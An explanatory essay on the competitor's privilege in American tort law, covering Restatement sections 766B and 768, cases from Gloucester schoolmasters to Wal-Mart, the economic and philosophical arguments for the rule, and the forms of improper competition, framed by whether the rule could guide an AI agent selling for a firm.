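# The competitor's privilege in tort law as a limit on how AI agents may treat rivals

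## What does the competitor's privilege allow?

The competitor's privilege is a rule of American tort law that lets a business take customers from a rival by proper means, even if the rival fails as a result. Suppose two firms, A and B, supply clean linen to restaurants in the same city. B's customers have no contracts that commit them to stay. A writes to them and offers the same service for 15 percent less. Most of them switch, and within a year B cannot pay its rent and closes. A brought this about on purpose, but B has no claim against A. Page wrote in *The Law Of Contracts* that when a business draws customers away with lower rates or better goods, the rival has no claim, "no matter how great the damage may be."

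### Why the tort needs an exception

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In *Fred Siegel Co., L.P.A. v. Arter & Hadden* (1999), the Ohio Supreme Court described tort law as a means of redress for people harmed by such wrongs. Tortious interference is the tort of intentionally and improperly disrupting someone's contract or expected business with a third party. It protects people's dealings with others, while the more familiar torts protect their bodies and belongings.

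The standard definition of interference with expected business comes from section 766B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements to summarize common-law rules. Courts often follow them, but they are not law. Chief Judge Wood (1980), in *M & M Rental Tools, Inc. v. Milchem, Inc.*, adopted section 766B for New Mexico. Under that section, a person owes damages if he intentionally and improperly interferes with another's prospective relation, meaning business that a firm expects but has no contractual right to. He may interfere by causing a third party not to do business with the plaintiff, or by preventing the plaintiff from getting or keeping the business. B's linen orders for next month are a prospective relation.

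Whether a competitor is liable depends largely on the word "improperly." In *Penna v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc*, Justice Arabian (1995) recited the elements of the tort that the California Supreme Court had listed in an earlier case about a real estate broker, and that list included no such word. The plaintiff needed a relationship that would probably bring future economic benefit, the defendant's knowledge of it, intentional acts designed to disrupt it, actual disruption, and resulting damage. Firm A's conduct satisfies all five elements. It knew who washed the restaurants' linen, wrote to the restaurants to end that arrangement, and succeeded.

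Competition "literally is an intentional interference" with a rival's expected business, according to *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims* in the Business Torts and Unfair Competition Handbook. Arabian quotes Professor Carl Auerbach, who said at the Institute's own proceedings that foreign lawyers reading the first Restatement might conclude that "the whole competitive order of American industry is prima facie illegal," meaning unlawful unless the defendant can justify it.

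The exception for competitors removes this absurdity. The Seventh Circuit, in *Speakers of Sport, Inc. v. ProServ, Inc.* (1999), called it the "competitor's privilege" and treated it as a defense to the tort. It covers much more than price cuts. The Arizona treatise section *Competitor's Qualified Privilege* collects cases in which the privilege defeated claims by a rancher who lost some grazing land and the only well to a competitor who bought first, an employer whose competitor hired away his employees, and a coin-laundry operator whose competitor replaced him in an apartment building.

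### The four elements of section 768

Section 768 of the Second Restatement, published in 1979, contains the most widely cited version of the rule. It applies to prospective relations and to contracts terminable at will, which either side may end at any time without breach. Competition alone does not excuse a rival who induces a customer to break a fixed-term contract. Where section 768 applies, it protects a competitor who meets all four of its conditions.

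The relation has to concern "a matter involved in the competition" between the two firms. Under a comment in the first Restatement, which a dissenting judge quoted in a Third Circuit case (1975), A may be free to persuade a customer not to deal with C, a competitor, but not free to use the same means to persuade that customer to avoid D, who does not compete with A. The judges in that case disagreed about when competition ends. An insurance agent had sold a customer a million-dollar life policy from Jefferson Standard. A specialist at a rival insurer, Equitable, then telephoned the customer, told him the policy would hurt him more than help him, and mentioned that he could stop payment on his check. The dissenter thought a jury could find that competition had ended once the customer accepted the policy and paid. The majority held Equitable's call privileged because the agent owed Equitable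 a duty of loyalty and had breached it by bringing in Jefferson Standard at all.

The competitor must also avoid "wrongful means," methods that forfeit the privilege and are now more commonly called "improper means," the phrase used in the 1939 Restatement. Wood quotes a list from an Oregon decision: violence, threats or other intimidation, deceit, bribery, unfounded litigation, defamation and disparaging falsehood. Courts disagree about what else the phrase covers, but it does not include mere bad manners. In the New Mexico case, Briggs was visiting the premises of his former employer, which rented out pumps, when a customer called to ask for one. Briggs, who now worked for a competitor, asked for the telephone, offered his new employer's pump, and got the rental. The plaintiff complained that he had exploited the manager's absence, failed to mind his own business and not behaved as a guest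 should. Wood considered only motive and means, rather than all of section 768, and found nothing improper in Briggs's conduct. One judge dissented, reasoning that Briggs had taken business that belonged to the plaintiff.

Antitrust law also limits the privilege, because the competitor's action must not "create or continue an unlawful restraint of trade." The 1939 text denied the privilege on this ground only if the competitor intended an illegal restraint, whereas the 1979 text applies to any action that has that effect. On its face, the later version leaves a firm less room to defend itself by saying it intended no restraint.

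The last condition requires only that the competitor's purpose be "at least in part" to advance his interest in competing. A firm owner who dislikes his rival and would enjoy seeing him fail keeps the privilege if he also aims to win business.

In the Ohio case, a lawyer, Karen Bauernschmidt, left the Siegel law firm after ten years, joined Arter & Hadden, and wrote to Siegel's clients that she would like to continue their professional relationship. Clients may dismiss their lawyers at any time, so the contracts were terminable at will and section 768 applied. The Ohio Supreme Court saw no real dispute about three of the elements, because the two firms were competing for this work, nobody had restrained trade, and the purpose was competitive. It was still unresolved whether she had used Siegel's client list, which was 63 pages long and possibly a trade secret, or had wrongfully disclosed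 the firm's fee arrangements. The court sent the interference claims back to the trial court, along with a separate claim for misappropriation of trade secrets.

A defendant who fails to meet one of the elements of section 768 loses its protection but may still win the lawsuit. In Ohio the court would then weigh the seven factors in section 767, which include the nature of the conduct, the motive, the interests on both sides and how directly the conduct caused the harm. That inquiry is open-ended and its result is uncertain, so much of section 768's practical value is that a competitor who satisfies it avoids the inquiry.

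### Who has to prove what

In the 1939 Restatement, section 768 was titled "Privilege of Competitor" and began "One is privileged purposely to cause" a third person not to deal with a competitor. In the 1979 version, the competitor "does not interfere improperly." The four conditions stayed much the same, but competition was no longer described as a privilege. A privilege excuses conduct that would otherwise be a tort, and defendants ordinarily have to prove their excuses. If interference is a tort only when it is improper, fair competition needs no excuse, and Wood thought it logical that the plaintiff should prove the impropriety.

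The Institute did not go that far itself. According to Wood, its drafters dropped "privilege" because interference does not fit the pattern of other intentional torts, in which the plaintiff's basic case and the defendant's excuse are easy to tell apart. They picked "improper" as a neutral word that could acquire a meaning of its own. On the burden of proof they took no position, and the states have gone different ways:

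- In California, since Arabian's opinion, the plaintiff must plead and prove conduct that was "wrongful by some legal measure other than the fact of interference itself."
- Wood's approach in New Mexico has two stages. The plaintiff proves improper interference, and only then does the defendant have to prove any privilege he relies on. Arkansas divides the burden in a similar way, according to *The Interference Torts*.
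- The Third Circuit read Pennsylvania law as requiring the plaintiff to plead and prove that no privilege existed.
- The Ohio Supreme Court wrote of the defendant "establishing" that his conduct falls within section 768.

The Institute did take a side in a separate work, the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition (1995). According to the Business Torts and Unfair Competition Handbook, that Restatement rejected the idea that competition is a privilege the defendant must prove.

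The burden of proof can decide a case. The insurance agent argued on appeal that Equitable had forfeited the privilege by not pleading it in its answer. The Third Circuit replied that he had to prove the absence of privilege, found too little evidence of that in the record, and set aside the jury's $27,000 award. In the California case, John Della Penna bought Lexus cars in the United States and exported them to Japan until Toyota warned its dealers not to supply him. The trial judge told the jury that Toyota's interference had to be "wrongful," and the jury found for Toyota by nine votes to three. An appeals court ordered a new trial because of that word, but the state supreme court restored the verdict.

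The burden of proof affects the cost of a lawsuit as well as its outcome. According to Arabian, critics of the older rule complained that a plaintiff who had to prove so little could put a rival through long and expensive litigation over conduct that businesses considered ordinary. Suppose A's salesman had telephoned the restaurants instead of writing, and no one could now establish what he told them. B would lose if it had to prove that A used improper means, but if A had to prove that it used none, A might have to pay damages for a lawful sale.

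The Institute has since revised its whole treatment of the subject in Farnsworth, *Restatement Third, Torts* (2020), the volume on economic harm. The volume supersedes a number of sections of the Second Restatement and gives interference with contract and interference with economic expectation a section each. According to a 2018 draft comment on The ALI Adviser, the Institute's website, the Second treated the two as branches of one tort, while the new chapter makes them distinct torts with different elements. The drafters did not intend their new framework for interference with contract to change results substantially, but Hill and Cetrino, in *Tortious Interference*, argue that the new Restatement revolutionizes how courts should approach these claims. A new Restatement does not by itself change state law, including the 1999 decision in which Ohio's high court adopted section 768.

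### The linen firms under the test

The privilege clearly covers A's letter. The two firms compete for restaurant linen business, and an honest offer of a lower price is not an improper means. A acted alone and left every other laundry free to bid. It wanted the restaurants' business, so its purpose was competitive, whatever its owner felt about B.

Suppose now that B also sells the same restaurants pest control, which A does not sell. A persuades the restaurants to buy pest control from another company, hoping to reduce B's cash and so weaken its laundry business. A has told no lies and has a competitive purpose, but section 768 no longer covers its conduct because the two firms do not compete for the restaurants' pest control business.

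If A's letter in the linen example also said that B had failed a hygiene inspection, and A knew this was untrue, A would be using improper means even though the lower price was genuine. The improper means would be an injurious falsehood, which is a false statement about a rival's goods or business that causes financial loss.

Suppose A tells no lie but, before writing to anyone, agrees with C, the city's third laundry, that A will pursue B's customers north of the river, C will pursue those to the south, and neither will bid against the other. The restaurants may well pay less for a while, but A's campaign carries out an agreement between competitors to divide up customers. Antitrust law forbids such agreements, so A fails the condition about restraints of trade.

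Finally, suppose A acts alone again but has no interest in the linen trade. Its owner has a grudge, washes linen at a loss, and plans to shut down as soon as B is gone. Elliott (1909) considered a similar complaint in the Minnesota case *Tuttle v. Buck*, in which a barber alleged that a rich banker had set up a rival barber shop for no legitimate purpose of his own. Elliott accepted that drawing off customers with lower prices is generally fair competition, but he wrote that it was "a perversion of terms" to call it fair competition when someone runs a business at a loss solely to ruin another person.

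B closes in all of these versions. Suppose A replaces its salesman with an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages and setting prices, toward a goal that its principal, firm A, has given it. The agent can write to every restaurant in the city within a minute and offer each a different price before anyone at A has read the messages. Can the rule that governs how the salesman may treat B also guide the agent?

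## Why is taking a rival's customers not a wrong?

Whether the privilege can guide an AI agent depends partly on why the law grants it. English judges built the rule case by case over nearly five centuries, and most gave their reasons briefly. Philosophers and economists later developed those reasons into fuller arguments, each of which assumes something about how customers and markets behave.

### Schools, ducks and a cannon

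In 1410 two grammar-school masters in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. They had charged 40 pence or two shillings a quarter for each child and could now get only 12 pence, according to the record in *Legal History*, Boston University School of Law's database of medieval law reports. The record does not give the newcomer's fees.

The masters' lawyer, Skrene, compared the school to a market, whose owner could sue anyone who set up a second market to its damage. Justice Hankford compared it to a mill instead. If a neighbor builds a mill and mine earns less, I have suffered *damnum absque injuria*, damage without a legal wrong, but I could sue a miller who stopped the water from reaching my mill. Justice Hill added that a second teacher, as learned as the first, does a virtuous and charitable thing and makes life easier for the people.

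The masters lost, and the court fined them. The case is a less clear precedent than its fame suggests, because the judges also had other grounds. Hankford and Hill noted that the masters had no lasting property interest in their posts, and Chief Justice Thirning thought teaching children was a spiritual matter, which his court could not try.

Three centuries later, Chief Justice Holt relied on the Gloucester case in *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), reprinted in edited form in the Ames Foundation's property law teaching materials, *Establishing the Distinction Between Meus and Tuus*. Keeble kept a decoy pond, a trap into which tame ducks lured wild ones, and sold what he caught. Hickeringill, who had his own decoy, fired guns from his own land to scare the birds away from Keeble's pond. They stayed away for four months, and a jury awarded Keeble £20.

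Hickeringill's lawyers argued that a man may shoot on his own ground and that Keeble did not own wild ducks. Holt upheld the award anyway. He wrote that Keeble would have had no claim if Hickeringill had built another decoy nearby and drawn off the birds, because Hickeringill "had as much liberty to make and use a decoy as the plaintiff." Returning to the schoolmasters, Holt said that a new school may attract the old school's pupils, but if its owner lies in wait with guns and frightens the boys off the road, the old schoolmaster can sue.

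The surviving reports of *Keeble* differ on how much the ducks' location mattered. In the short report, *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, Holt relies partly on the fact that the ducks were in Keeble's pond and so in his possession. In the longer version, reportedly taken from Holt's own manuscript and first printed in 1815, he says that Keeble was suing over the disturbance to his trade, not the loss of the birds. A shopkeeper does not possess his customers, even while they are in the shop, but either report would support his claim against a rival who frightened them away. Both reports include Holt's example of the frightened schoolboys, who are likewise not in their schoolmaster's possession.

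*Tarleton v M'Gawley*, from the early 1790s, was a real case resembling Holt's imaginary gunman. Two British ships were trading off the coast of West Africa. When a canoe set out from the shore to trade with one of them, M'Gawley, the master of the other ship, the Othello, fired a cannon at it. The shot killed one of the Africans on board and frightened the others out of trading with his rival, according to Quimbee's study guide summary of the case. M'Gawley's excuse was that the Africans owed him a debt and that he would not let them trade with anyone else until they paid. Lord Kenyon held him liable to the rival ship's owners, even though they had no contract with the people in the canoe and had lost only a prospective relation.

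### Rivalry without guns

Unlike these cases, *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1889) tested how far competitors could go without violence. A group of shipowners had formed an association, known as a conference, to keep the profits of the China trade among themselves. They gave a 5 percent rebate to merchants who shipped only with members, and threatened to drop any agent who also served Mogul, a company they had shut out. When Mogul sent ships to load cargo, the conference sent more ships and undercut it. Lord Esher, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought they had cut freight rates further than any trade purpose could explain.

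The majority found for the conference. Lord Justice Bowen saw a conflict between Mogul's right to protection in its trade and the defendants' right to run their business as they thought best, so long as they wronged nobody. He resolved it by setting limits on how traders may compete. They may not damage another's business by fraud or misrepresentation. "Intimidation, obstruction, and molestation are forbidden," and so is intentionally bringing about a violation of someone's rights, contractual or otherwise, without just cause. The conference had done none of these things and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition" in the interest of its own trade.

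Bowen's short list is an ancestor of the modern test for improper means. His colleague Lord Justice Fry explained why the judges did not want a longer one, writing that to draw a line between fair and unfair competition "passes the power of the courts." When the case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, as *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* (1891), Lord Bramwell asked what competition could be unfair if it was neither forcible nor fraudulent. The Lords agreed that Mogul had no claim, although most of them thought the members could not have enforced the agreement against one another.

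*Mogul* is out of date on this point. Modern competition law in Britain would treat the conference as a cartel, and in the United States the agreement would probably fail section 768's condition about restraints of trade. The decision still carries more weight for a firm that acts alone.

Esher's dissent left open whether a wish to hurt the rival could turn lawful competition into a tort. The House of Lords answered in *Allen v Flood* (1897), a labor dispute. Flood and Taylor were shipwrights repairing a ship's woodwork. The ironworkers objected to them because they had done iron work elsewhere, and Allen, an official of the ironworkers' union, told the employer that his members would stop work unless the two men went. The employer dismissed them, which broke no contract because they were hired by the day. A jury found that Allen had acted maliciously, but the Lords decided for him by six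 to three because he had done nothing unlawful, and a bad motive did not make a lawful act wrongful.

Four years later, in the House of Lords case *Quinn v Leathem*, Lord Macnaghten wrote that *Allen v Flood* "laid down no new law." The House ruled against union officials who had combined to injure a butcher, so English law continued to treat malicious combinations more strictly than individuals. Many American courts never accepted that motive is irrelevant when an individual acts alone. The Minnesota barber whose banker enemy opened a shop only to ruin him had a claim, but he would probably have lost in England under the reasoning in *Allen v Flood*.

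### Nobody owns a customer's choice

A person commits a tort against someone by violating a right that the other person holds against him, and leaving the other person worse off is not enough. This idea is already present in Hankford's mill example, and the legal philosophers Peter Benson and Arthur Ripstein have given the most systematic versions of it. Benson's *The Basis for Excluding Liability for Economic Loss in Tort Law* (1995) applies it to careless conduct, explaining why someone who loses money because a stranger damaged a third party's property usually cannot recover it. The same reasoning applies when a business loses customers to a competitor.

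In the linen example, B owns its washing machines and vans. If a restaurant has promised to use B for a year, B also has a contractual right to that restaurant's business. But these restaurants have promised nothing beyond the current order, and any of them may leave tomorrow for no reason. Since B has no right that a restaurant stay, A violates no right of B's by giving the restaurant a reason to leave. If B did have such a right against A, A would need B's permission to serve a willing customer, and B would have partial control over the restaurant's choice of laundry.

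In *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein distinguishes a person's means, his body and property, from the context in which he uses them. A takes away B's means if it burns B's vans. If A instead offers a lower price, B keeps all its vans and machines, but fewer people want what B can do with them. People's choices constantly change the context in which others act, and no one could be free to decide anything if each change needed the consent of everyone it affected.

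The old law of markets and ferries fits this account. Holt accepted that the holder of a royal franchise to run a market or ferry could sue a newcomer merely for competing, because the franchise gave its holder an exclusive right that an ordinary schoolmaster or duck-catcher lacked.

One might object that B's work has earned it something, even without a franchise. Justice Livingston made a similar argument in *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York case also reprinted in the Ames Foundation materials. Post's hounds were chasing a fox across waste land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. The majority held that pursuit alone gave Post no right to the fox, however "uncourteous or unkind" Pierson had been, and that a looser rule would cause endless quarrels. Livingston, dissenting, asked who would keep a pack of hounds if "a saucy intruder" could take the fox at the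 end of the chase. B's owner, who spent years getting to know the city's chefs, could ask much the same question about A.

But the chefs, unlike the fox, can choose who washes their tablecloths. Giving B a right over the chefs as a reward for its effort would restrict them as well as A, so B's claim is weaker than Post's.

*Tarleton* is harder to explain with the rights argument. M'Gawley plainly wronged the people he shot at, but it is less obvious why he also wronged the owners of the other ship, who had no right to the Africans' business and could not have complained if he had won it by offering better prices. Holt's answer was that a person has a claim whenever someone does "a violent or malicious act" to his way of earning a living. That rule is sensible, but it recognizes a right beyond those a person has in his body, goods and contracts. A defender of Benson and Ripstein can reply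 that M'Gawley could not appeal to the traders' freedom to choose, because he had taken it from them. That reply removes M'Gawley's defense but doesn't quite explain why the shipowners had a claim.

The rights argument depends on customers choosing freely. If a chef switches from B to A because A lied about B's hygiene, A cannot say that it was only respecting the chef's decision, because that decision was based on the lie.

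### What B loses, others gain

Hill's remark about easing the people points to a different reason for the privilege. When A takes B's customers, B's loss is real, but much of it becomes savings for the customers or profit for A. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect that reaches other people through prices and sales. It does not itself destroy anything, whereas burning B's vans would.

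Suppose B washes linen for 40 restaurants and charges each of them $1,000 a month. The table shows who would gain or lose each month, and how much, if A took all 40 customers by each of three methods. The figures are invented and assume that the amount of linen stays the same.

| | A is more efficient and charges $850 | A is equally efficient and charges $850 | A lies about B and charges $1,050 |
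|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of serving one restaurant | B $900, A $800 | B $800, A $800 | B $900, A $950 |
| Restaurants | +$6,000 | +$6,000 | −$2,000 |
| A | +$2,000 | +$2,000 | +$4,000 |
| B | −$4,000 | −$8,000 | −$4,000 |
| Total | +$4,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |

In the first column, B loses $4,000 a month and the others gain $8,000. The $4,000 difference is a real saving, because A uses less labor, fuel and water to wash the same tablecloths. If A had to compensate B for its whole loss, A would owe $4,000 a month but make a profit of only $2,000, so it would not make the offer.

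The second column shows a pure transfer. B had been charging well above its costs, and A's arrival moves that margin to the restaurants and to A. Society as a whole is no richer until the lower price leads some restaurants to order more linen. The argument for letting A compete is therefore weaker here than the restaurants' savings suggest. But the prospect of entry does discourage firms like B from overcharging.

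When A lies, B loses exactly as much as it did in the first column, but the work goes to the less efficient laundry, and the restaurants each pay $50 more to avoid a hygiene problem that does not exist. The size of the rival's loss therefore cannot show whether the competition was good for anyone.

The table leaves out the costs of B's closing. Its machines may sell for less than they were worth in use, and its workers may spend months looking for jobs. If those costs come to $20,000, A's greater efficiency takes five months to make up for them. The costs also fall on a few people, while the 40 restaurants and their diners each gain only a little. Those few people may still have a valid complaint even if the total gains exceed the total costs.

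This argument assumes that buyers gain and keep gaining. But A might raise its price to $1,100 once B has gone and nobody else is ready to enter the market. Mogul could have made a similar point about the conference, which used low freight rates to keep competitors out. Bramwell doubted that judges could settle such questions. He said that courts decide cases about public policy without evidence of its effects, and that for all he knew the conference had prevented wasteful duplication of ships. His doubt applies whether a judge would condemn a price cut as harmful to the public or praise it. The welfare argument is therefore better support for a general rule that lets firms compete than for the claim that any particular act of competition did good.

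### Competition as a practice with rules

John Stuart Mill defended the rule at that general level in *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that whoever wins a place in a crowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. But he thought mankind is better off when this doesn't hold people back from pursuing their aims, and so "society admits no right, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to escape that kind of suffering. He thought society should step in only when someone wins by fraud, treachery or force, because allowing those methods is against the general interest. Bowen's list, thirty years later, largely overlaps with Mill's.

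In *Privilege, Malice, and Intent* (1894), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, considered a man who opens a shop in a village that can support only one, expecting and intending to ruin the deserving widow who already keeps a shop there. Holmes thought that anyone who knowingly inflicts such damage needs a justification. He believed the newcomer has one, but he wanted judges to admit that it rests on a judgment of policy. He stated that judgment in a dissent two years later: "free competition is worth more to society than it costs." Because he saw each privilege as a matter of policy, he also allowed that malice might defeat some of them, a view the majority in *Allen v Flood* rejected.

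In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath compares business to other practices in which people deliberately try to defeat one another. A defense lawyer tries to weaken honest testimony, and a tennis player hits the ball where her opponent cannot reach it. Treating family this way would be unkind, but it is acceptable in a trial or a match because the contest as a whole produces something worth having, such as reliable verdicts or good tennis, and would produce less of it if the participants held back.

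Heath argues that competition in business is valuable because firms bring about an efficient use of resources by competing on price and quality. A firm may therefore try to win a rival's customers without first weighing the effect on the rival, but only through tactics that belong to that kind of competition. Heath concludes in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that firms should not profit from market failures, even where the law lets them, for instance by exploiting what customers cannot know about a product or by pushing costs onto outsiders.

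Heath's standard is stricter than Bowen's list. Suppose A learns that the restaurants' owners never read renewal terms, so it buries a steep price rise on the last page. If A has made no false statement and the term is lawful, a court might find no improper means. Heath would still tell A to stop, because it is winning through the customers' ignorance rather than through better laundry.

The institutional argument assumes that the rules keep rivalry productive. Competitors can keep following the rules after their contest has stopped producing anything of value, as when firms spend more and more on advertising that only cancels out their rivals'. Whether any of the three assumptions holds when AI agents do the competing is a separate question, but the institutional argument is the most vulnerable to that change because people wrote the rules of business with human competitors in mind.

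### Hussain's objection

The philosopher Waheed Hussain thought that something can be wrong with a competitive institution even when it is efficient and everyone follows the rules. In *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020), he argued that members of a community owe one another a certain concern for their important interests. An institution that makes people compete for things like a livelihood works against that concern, because each person can get what he needs only by acting in ways that keep it from someone else. This creates a kind of estrangement between people who ought to be on the same side.

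The objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with sport. A tennis player who loses in the first round can usually still pay her rent, but B's owner may not be able to pay his. Hussain objects to what the rules require A's owner and B's owner to do to each other, so it doesn't answer him to say that the restaurants gained more than B's owner lost, or that B's owner never had a right to their business.

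A defender of the privilege can accept much of this and still deny that B should be able to sue A. The more people stand to lose, the stronger Hussain's concern is, and a legislature can reduce those losses through bankruptcy protection, unemployment benefits and health care that does not depend on having a job. A tort claim would be a poor substitute because it would make A pay for a feature of the economy that A did not design, and it would protect established laundries from people trying to start new ones. The restaurants, which are also members of the community, would keep paying the higher price.

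The limits on the privilege also make the rivalry less hostile, much as a footrace has a rule against tripping other runners. A can win the restaurants by washing linen well and cheaply, without its owner acting against B directly or wishing it harm. The privilege does not cover direct attacks, such as lying about B's hygiene or cutting off its water supply. Hussain's objection still largely applies to tactics that are profitable only because they weaken the rival, such as selling at a loss until B closes, and Bowen's list does not forbid those.

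## Which means of competing are improper?

Bowen's list of forbidden methods was short, and American courts have added little to it. In the New Mexico pump case, Wood quoted a longer list from Justice Linde's footnote in *Top Service Body Shop, Inc. v. Allstate Insurance* (1978), an Oregon case about car repairs. The main method missing from Linde's list is theft of trade secrets. Each forbidden method closely resembles a lawful one that can take just as many customers, and the difference often depends on a single fact, such as what a salesman knew or who received the money.

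### Fraud and sales talk

The Texas Supreme Court listed the elements of fraud in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Sturges* (2001). The statement must be false and material (it matters to the hearer's decision). The speaker must know it is false or make it recklessly, and must intend the hearer to act on it. The hearer must also rely on it. Suppose A tells the restaurants that the city health department has certified its laundry, when A has never applied for a certificate. A commits fraud against every restaurant that switches for that reason.

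If A only says that its linen is "the freshest in town," it is puffing, because no reasonable customer would take the boast as fact. But puffery can be specific. In 1995 the sports agency ProServ promised Ivan Rodriguez, a baseball catcher for the Texas Rangers, that it would get him between $2 million and $4 million in endorsements. Rodriguez left his agent, Speakers of Sport, whose contract was terminable at will. ProServ failed to find him significant endorsements, and after a year he left it too. His next agent won him a five-year, $42 million contract with the Rangers. Speakers then sued ProServ for the fee on that contract, claiming that ProServ had known it could not keep its promise.

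Chief Judge Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, agreed that the competitor's privilege does not cover fraud. But he worried that whenever a new agent promised to do better than the old one and failed, the old agent could try to persuade a jury that the promise was a lie from the start. He ruled against Speakers on two grounds. First, Illinois treats a false promise as fraud only when it is part of a larger scheme to defraud, and Speakers had shown just one promise. Posner acknowledged that most states reject that rule. Second, he thought a reasonable player would have understood ProServ to be expressing a hope, because the endorsement money would have to come from other companies, which ProServ could not force to pay. An offer to employ Rodriguez at $2 million a year would have been different.

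The second ground is more useful outside Illinois, but it has a weakness. Someone who expresses a hope implies that he has it. If ProServ's managers privately expected to find nothing, they misled Rodriguez about their expectations, no matter how uncertain the endorsement market was. Rodriguez did not think they had misled him. He testified that his agent at ProServ was "a very honest person."

### Lies and criticism about a rival

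False statements about a rival can give the rival a claim of its own. Under the Second Restatement, defamation is a false statement made to someone else that harms the reputation of a person or firm. The speaker must at least have been careless about the truth, and the law protects him in some settings, such as testimony in court. Injurious falsehood, which concerns goods or business, is harder to prove. B must show that it lost money and that A knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. "B's owner steals from his customers" is defamation if it is false, and "B's detergent rots cotton" may be an injurious falsehood.

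A may say both things if they are true, though they need not be exact in every detail. Stafford Rosenbaum's *7th Circuit Expands Wisconsin Law, Makes "Substantial Truthfulness" a Tortious Interference Defense* describes a 2016 case about people who had criticized a co-worker. Wisconsin law already held that truthful criticism could not support a claim for interference with an at-will job, and the federal appeals court extended this to criticism that was substantially true. If A writes that B failed a hygiene inspection on March 3, when B actually failed it on March 4, the same reasoning would protect A.

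A may also give its opinion that B's napkins look shabby. But adding "in my opinion" to a factual accusation does not protect A from liability. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can imply facts, and that the speaker may be liable if those facts are provably false.

A true statement can still mislead. Suppose A writes that "inspectors have cited B for mold," which happened once, 14 years ago, under a different owner. The common-law torts deal with such statements awkwardly, but the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets companies sue over false advertising, covers them more directly. In *McDavid Knee Guard, Inc. et al v. Nike USA, Inc* (2010), a federal court in Illinois wrote that the Act generally covers claims that are literally false and claims that are true or ambiguous but leave a false impression. The court found nothing false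 or misleading in what Nike had told colleges about their duty to buy its padded girdles. Statutes of this kind often go further than the common law's list of improper means.

### Threats and hard warnings

A threat of violence is the clearest case. If A's driver tells a chef he will get hurt unless he drops B, A has used the same means as M'Gawley did with his cannon. If the chef then switches, no one can tell from his decision which laundry he prefers.

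Warnings about lawful acts can be just as effective. In the Texas case, Harry Sturges and three others had a contract to buy a vacant lot next to a Wal-Mart store in Nederland, Texas. They hoped to lease it to Fleming Foods for a grocery store, but they needed Wal-Mart to approve a site plan change. One Wal-Mart manager indicated that it would. Another department wanted the lot to expand the store, so Wal-Mart refused approval. Its realtor told Fleming that Wal-Mart would move away if it could not get the land. Fleming did not want to open there without a Wal-Mart next door, so it withdrew. The four buyers gave up, and Wal-Mart bought the lot.

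A jury awarded the buyers $1 million for the loss and $500,000 in punitive damages. The state's high court reversed in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Sturges*. The buyers called the realtor's message an ultimatum, but Wal-Mart had every right to move its store. Their only real argument was that the message was false, and they had no evidence of that. Wal-Mart was in fact looking for stores it could not expand so that it could relocate them.

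A threat is usually proper if the speaker would be allowed to carry it out. Blackmail is an exception. Anyone may report tax fraud, but a man who says he will report a restaurant's tax fraud unless it changes laundries may be guilty of extortion. The Restatement also allows for liability over economic pressure, such as a refusal to buy from anyone who deals with a certain firm. Under one of its comments, courts should consider how coercive the pressure is, what harm it threatens, and how it affects competition and neutral parties.

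Courts have applied that comment cautiously. John Mason, the claimant in *Mason v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (1998), represented three manufacturers in their dealings with Wal-Mart. In 1991 Wal-Mart's president wrote to suppliers that the company preferred to deal with them directly, and all three manufacturers soon took Mason off the account. Mason argued that Wal-Mart had used its buying power out of greed. Justice Newbern replied that "profit motive" would describe the same thing, and that if Mason could go to a jury, so could anyone harmed when a business threatens not to buy unless it gets a better price.

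### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can drive away customers before any judge has ruled on it. If A sues B for infringing a patent on a folding machine, restaurants may leave B in case a court shuts B down. Farnsworth's Restatement volume has sections on two torts that apply here. A is liable for wrongful use of civil proceedings if it sued without probable cause and for a purpose other than winning the claim, and the case ended in B's favor. Abuse of process is the use of a legal procedure for a purpose it was not designed to serve. A could commit it even if its claim were sound, for instance by demanding B's customer records only to find out which customers to call.

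A lawsuit that fails was not necessarily unfounded. In his opinion in the Toyota case, Arabian recalled an earlier California decision in favor of the investment bank Bear Stearns. The court had refused to treat a potentially meritorious lawsuit as interference, because it did not want these torts to threaten people's access to the courts. That protection puts B at a disadvantage, because B usually has to defeat A's lawsuit before it can bring its own, and may have few customers left by then. Courts also apply the test to one suit at a time, which would matter if a firm could cheaply file hundreds.

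### Sabotage and hacking

Sabotage, such as cutting off the water to a rival's mill (Justice Hankford's example from 1410), is improper. A laundry may buy machines that wash twice as many tablecloths as its rival's, but it may not cut the rival's hoses. Ordinary property torts cover damage to a rival's vans and machines.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, forbids, among other things, obtaining information by intentionally entering a computer without authorization and intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. A business can sue if it suffers one of several listed harms, most often a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed into a system exceeds his authorized access only by entering areas that are closed to him, not by using open areas for a bad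 purpose. So A commits a crime if it logs in to B's scheduling system with a stolen password, but probably not if it reads the prices on B's public website every hour and undercuts them.

A competitor can sabotage a rival without breaking into its systems. Suppose A books 60 pickups from B under invented restaurant names, so that B's vans spend the morning at empty addresses while its real customers wait. A has used B's booking page as any customer would, but each booking is a lie that A intends B to rely on, so B can sue for fraud.

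### Bribes and discounts

A could win a restaurant's linen contract by taking $200 a month off its bill or by paying its head chef $200 a month in cash to choose A. The discount goes to the restaurant, but the cash goes to an employee who is supposed to choose a laundry for the restaurant's benefit, and it gives him a reason to choose badly. Commercial bribery laws generally forbid giving an employee or other agent a benefit, without his principal's consent, to influence how he conducts the principal's business. The payment is not a bribe if the restaurant's owner knows about it and approves.

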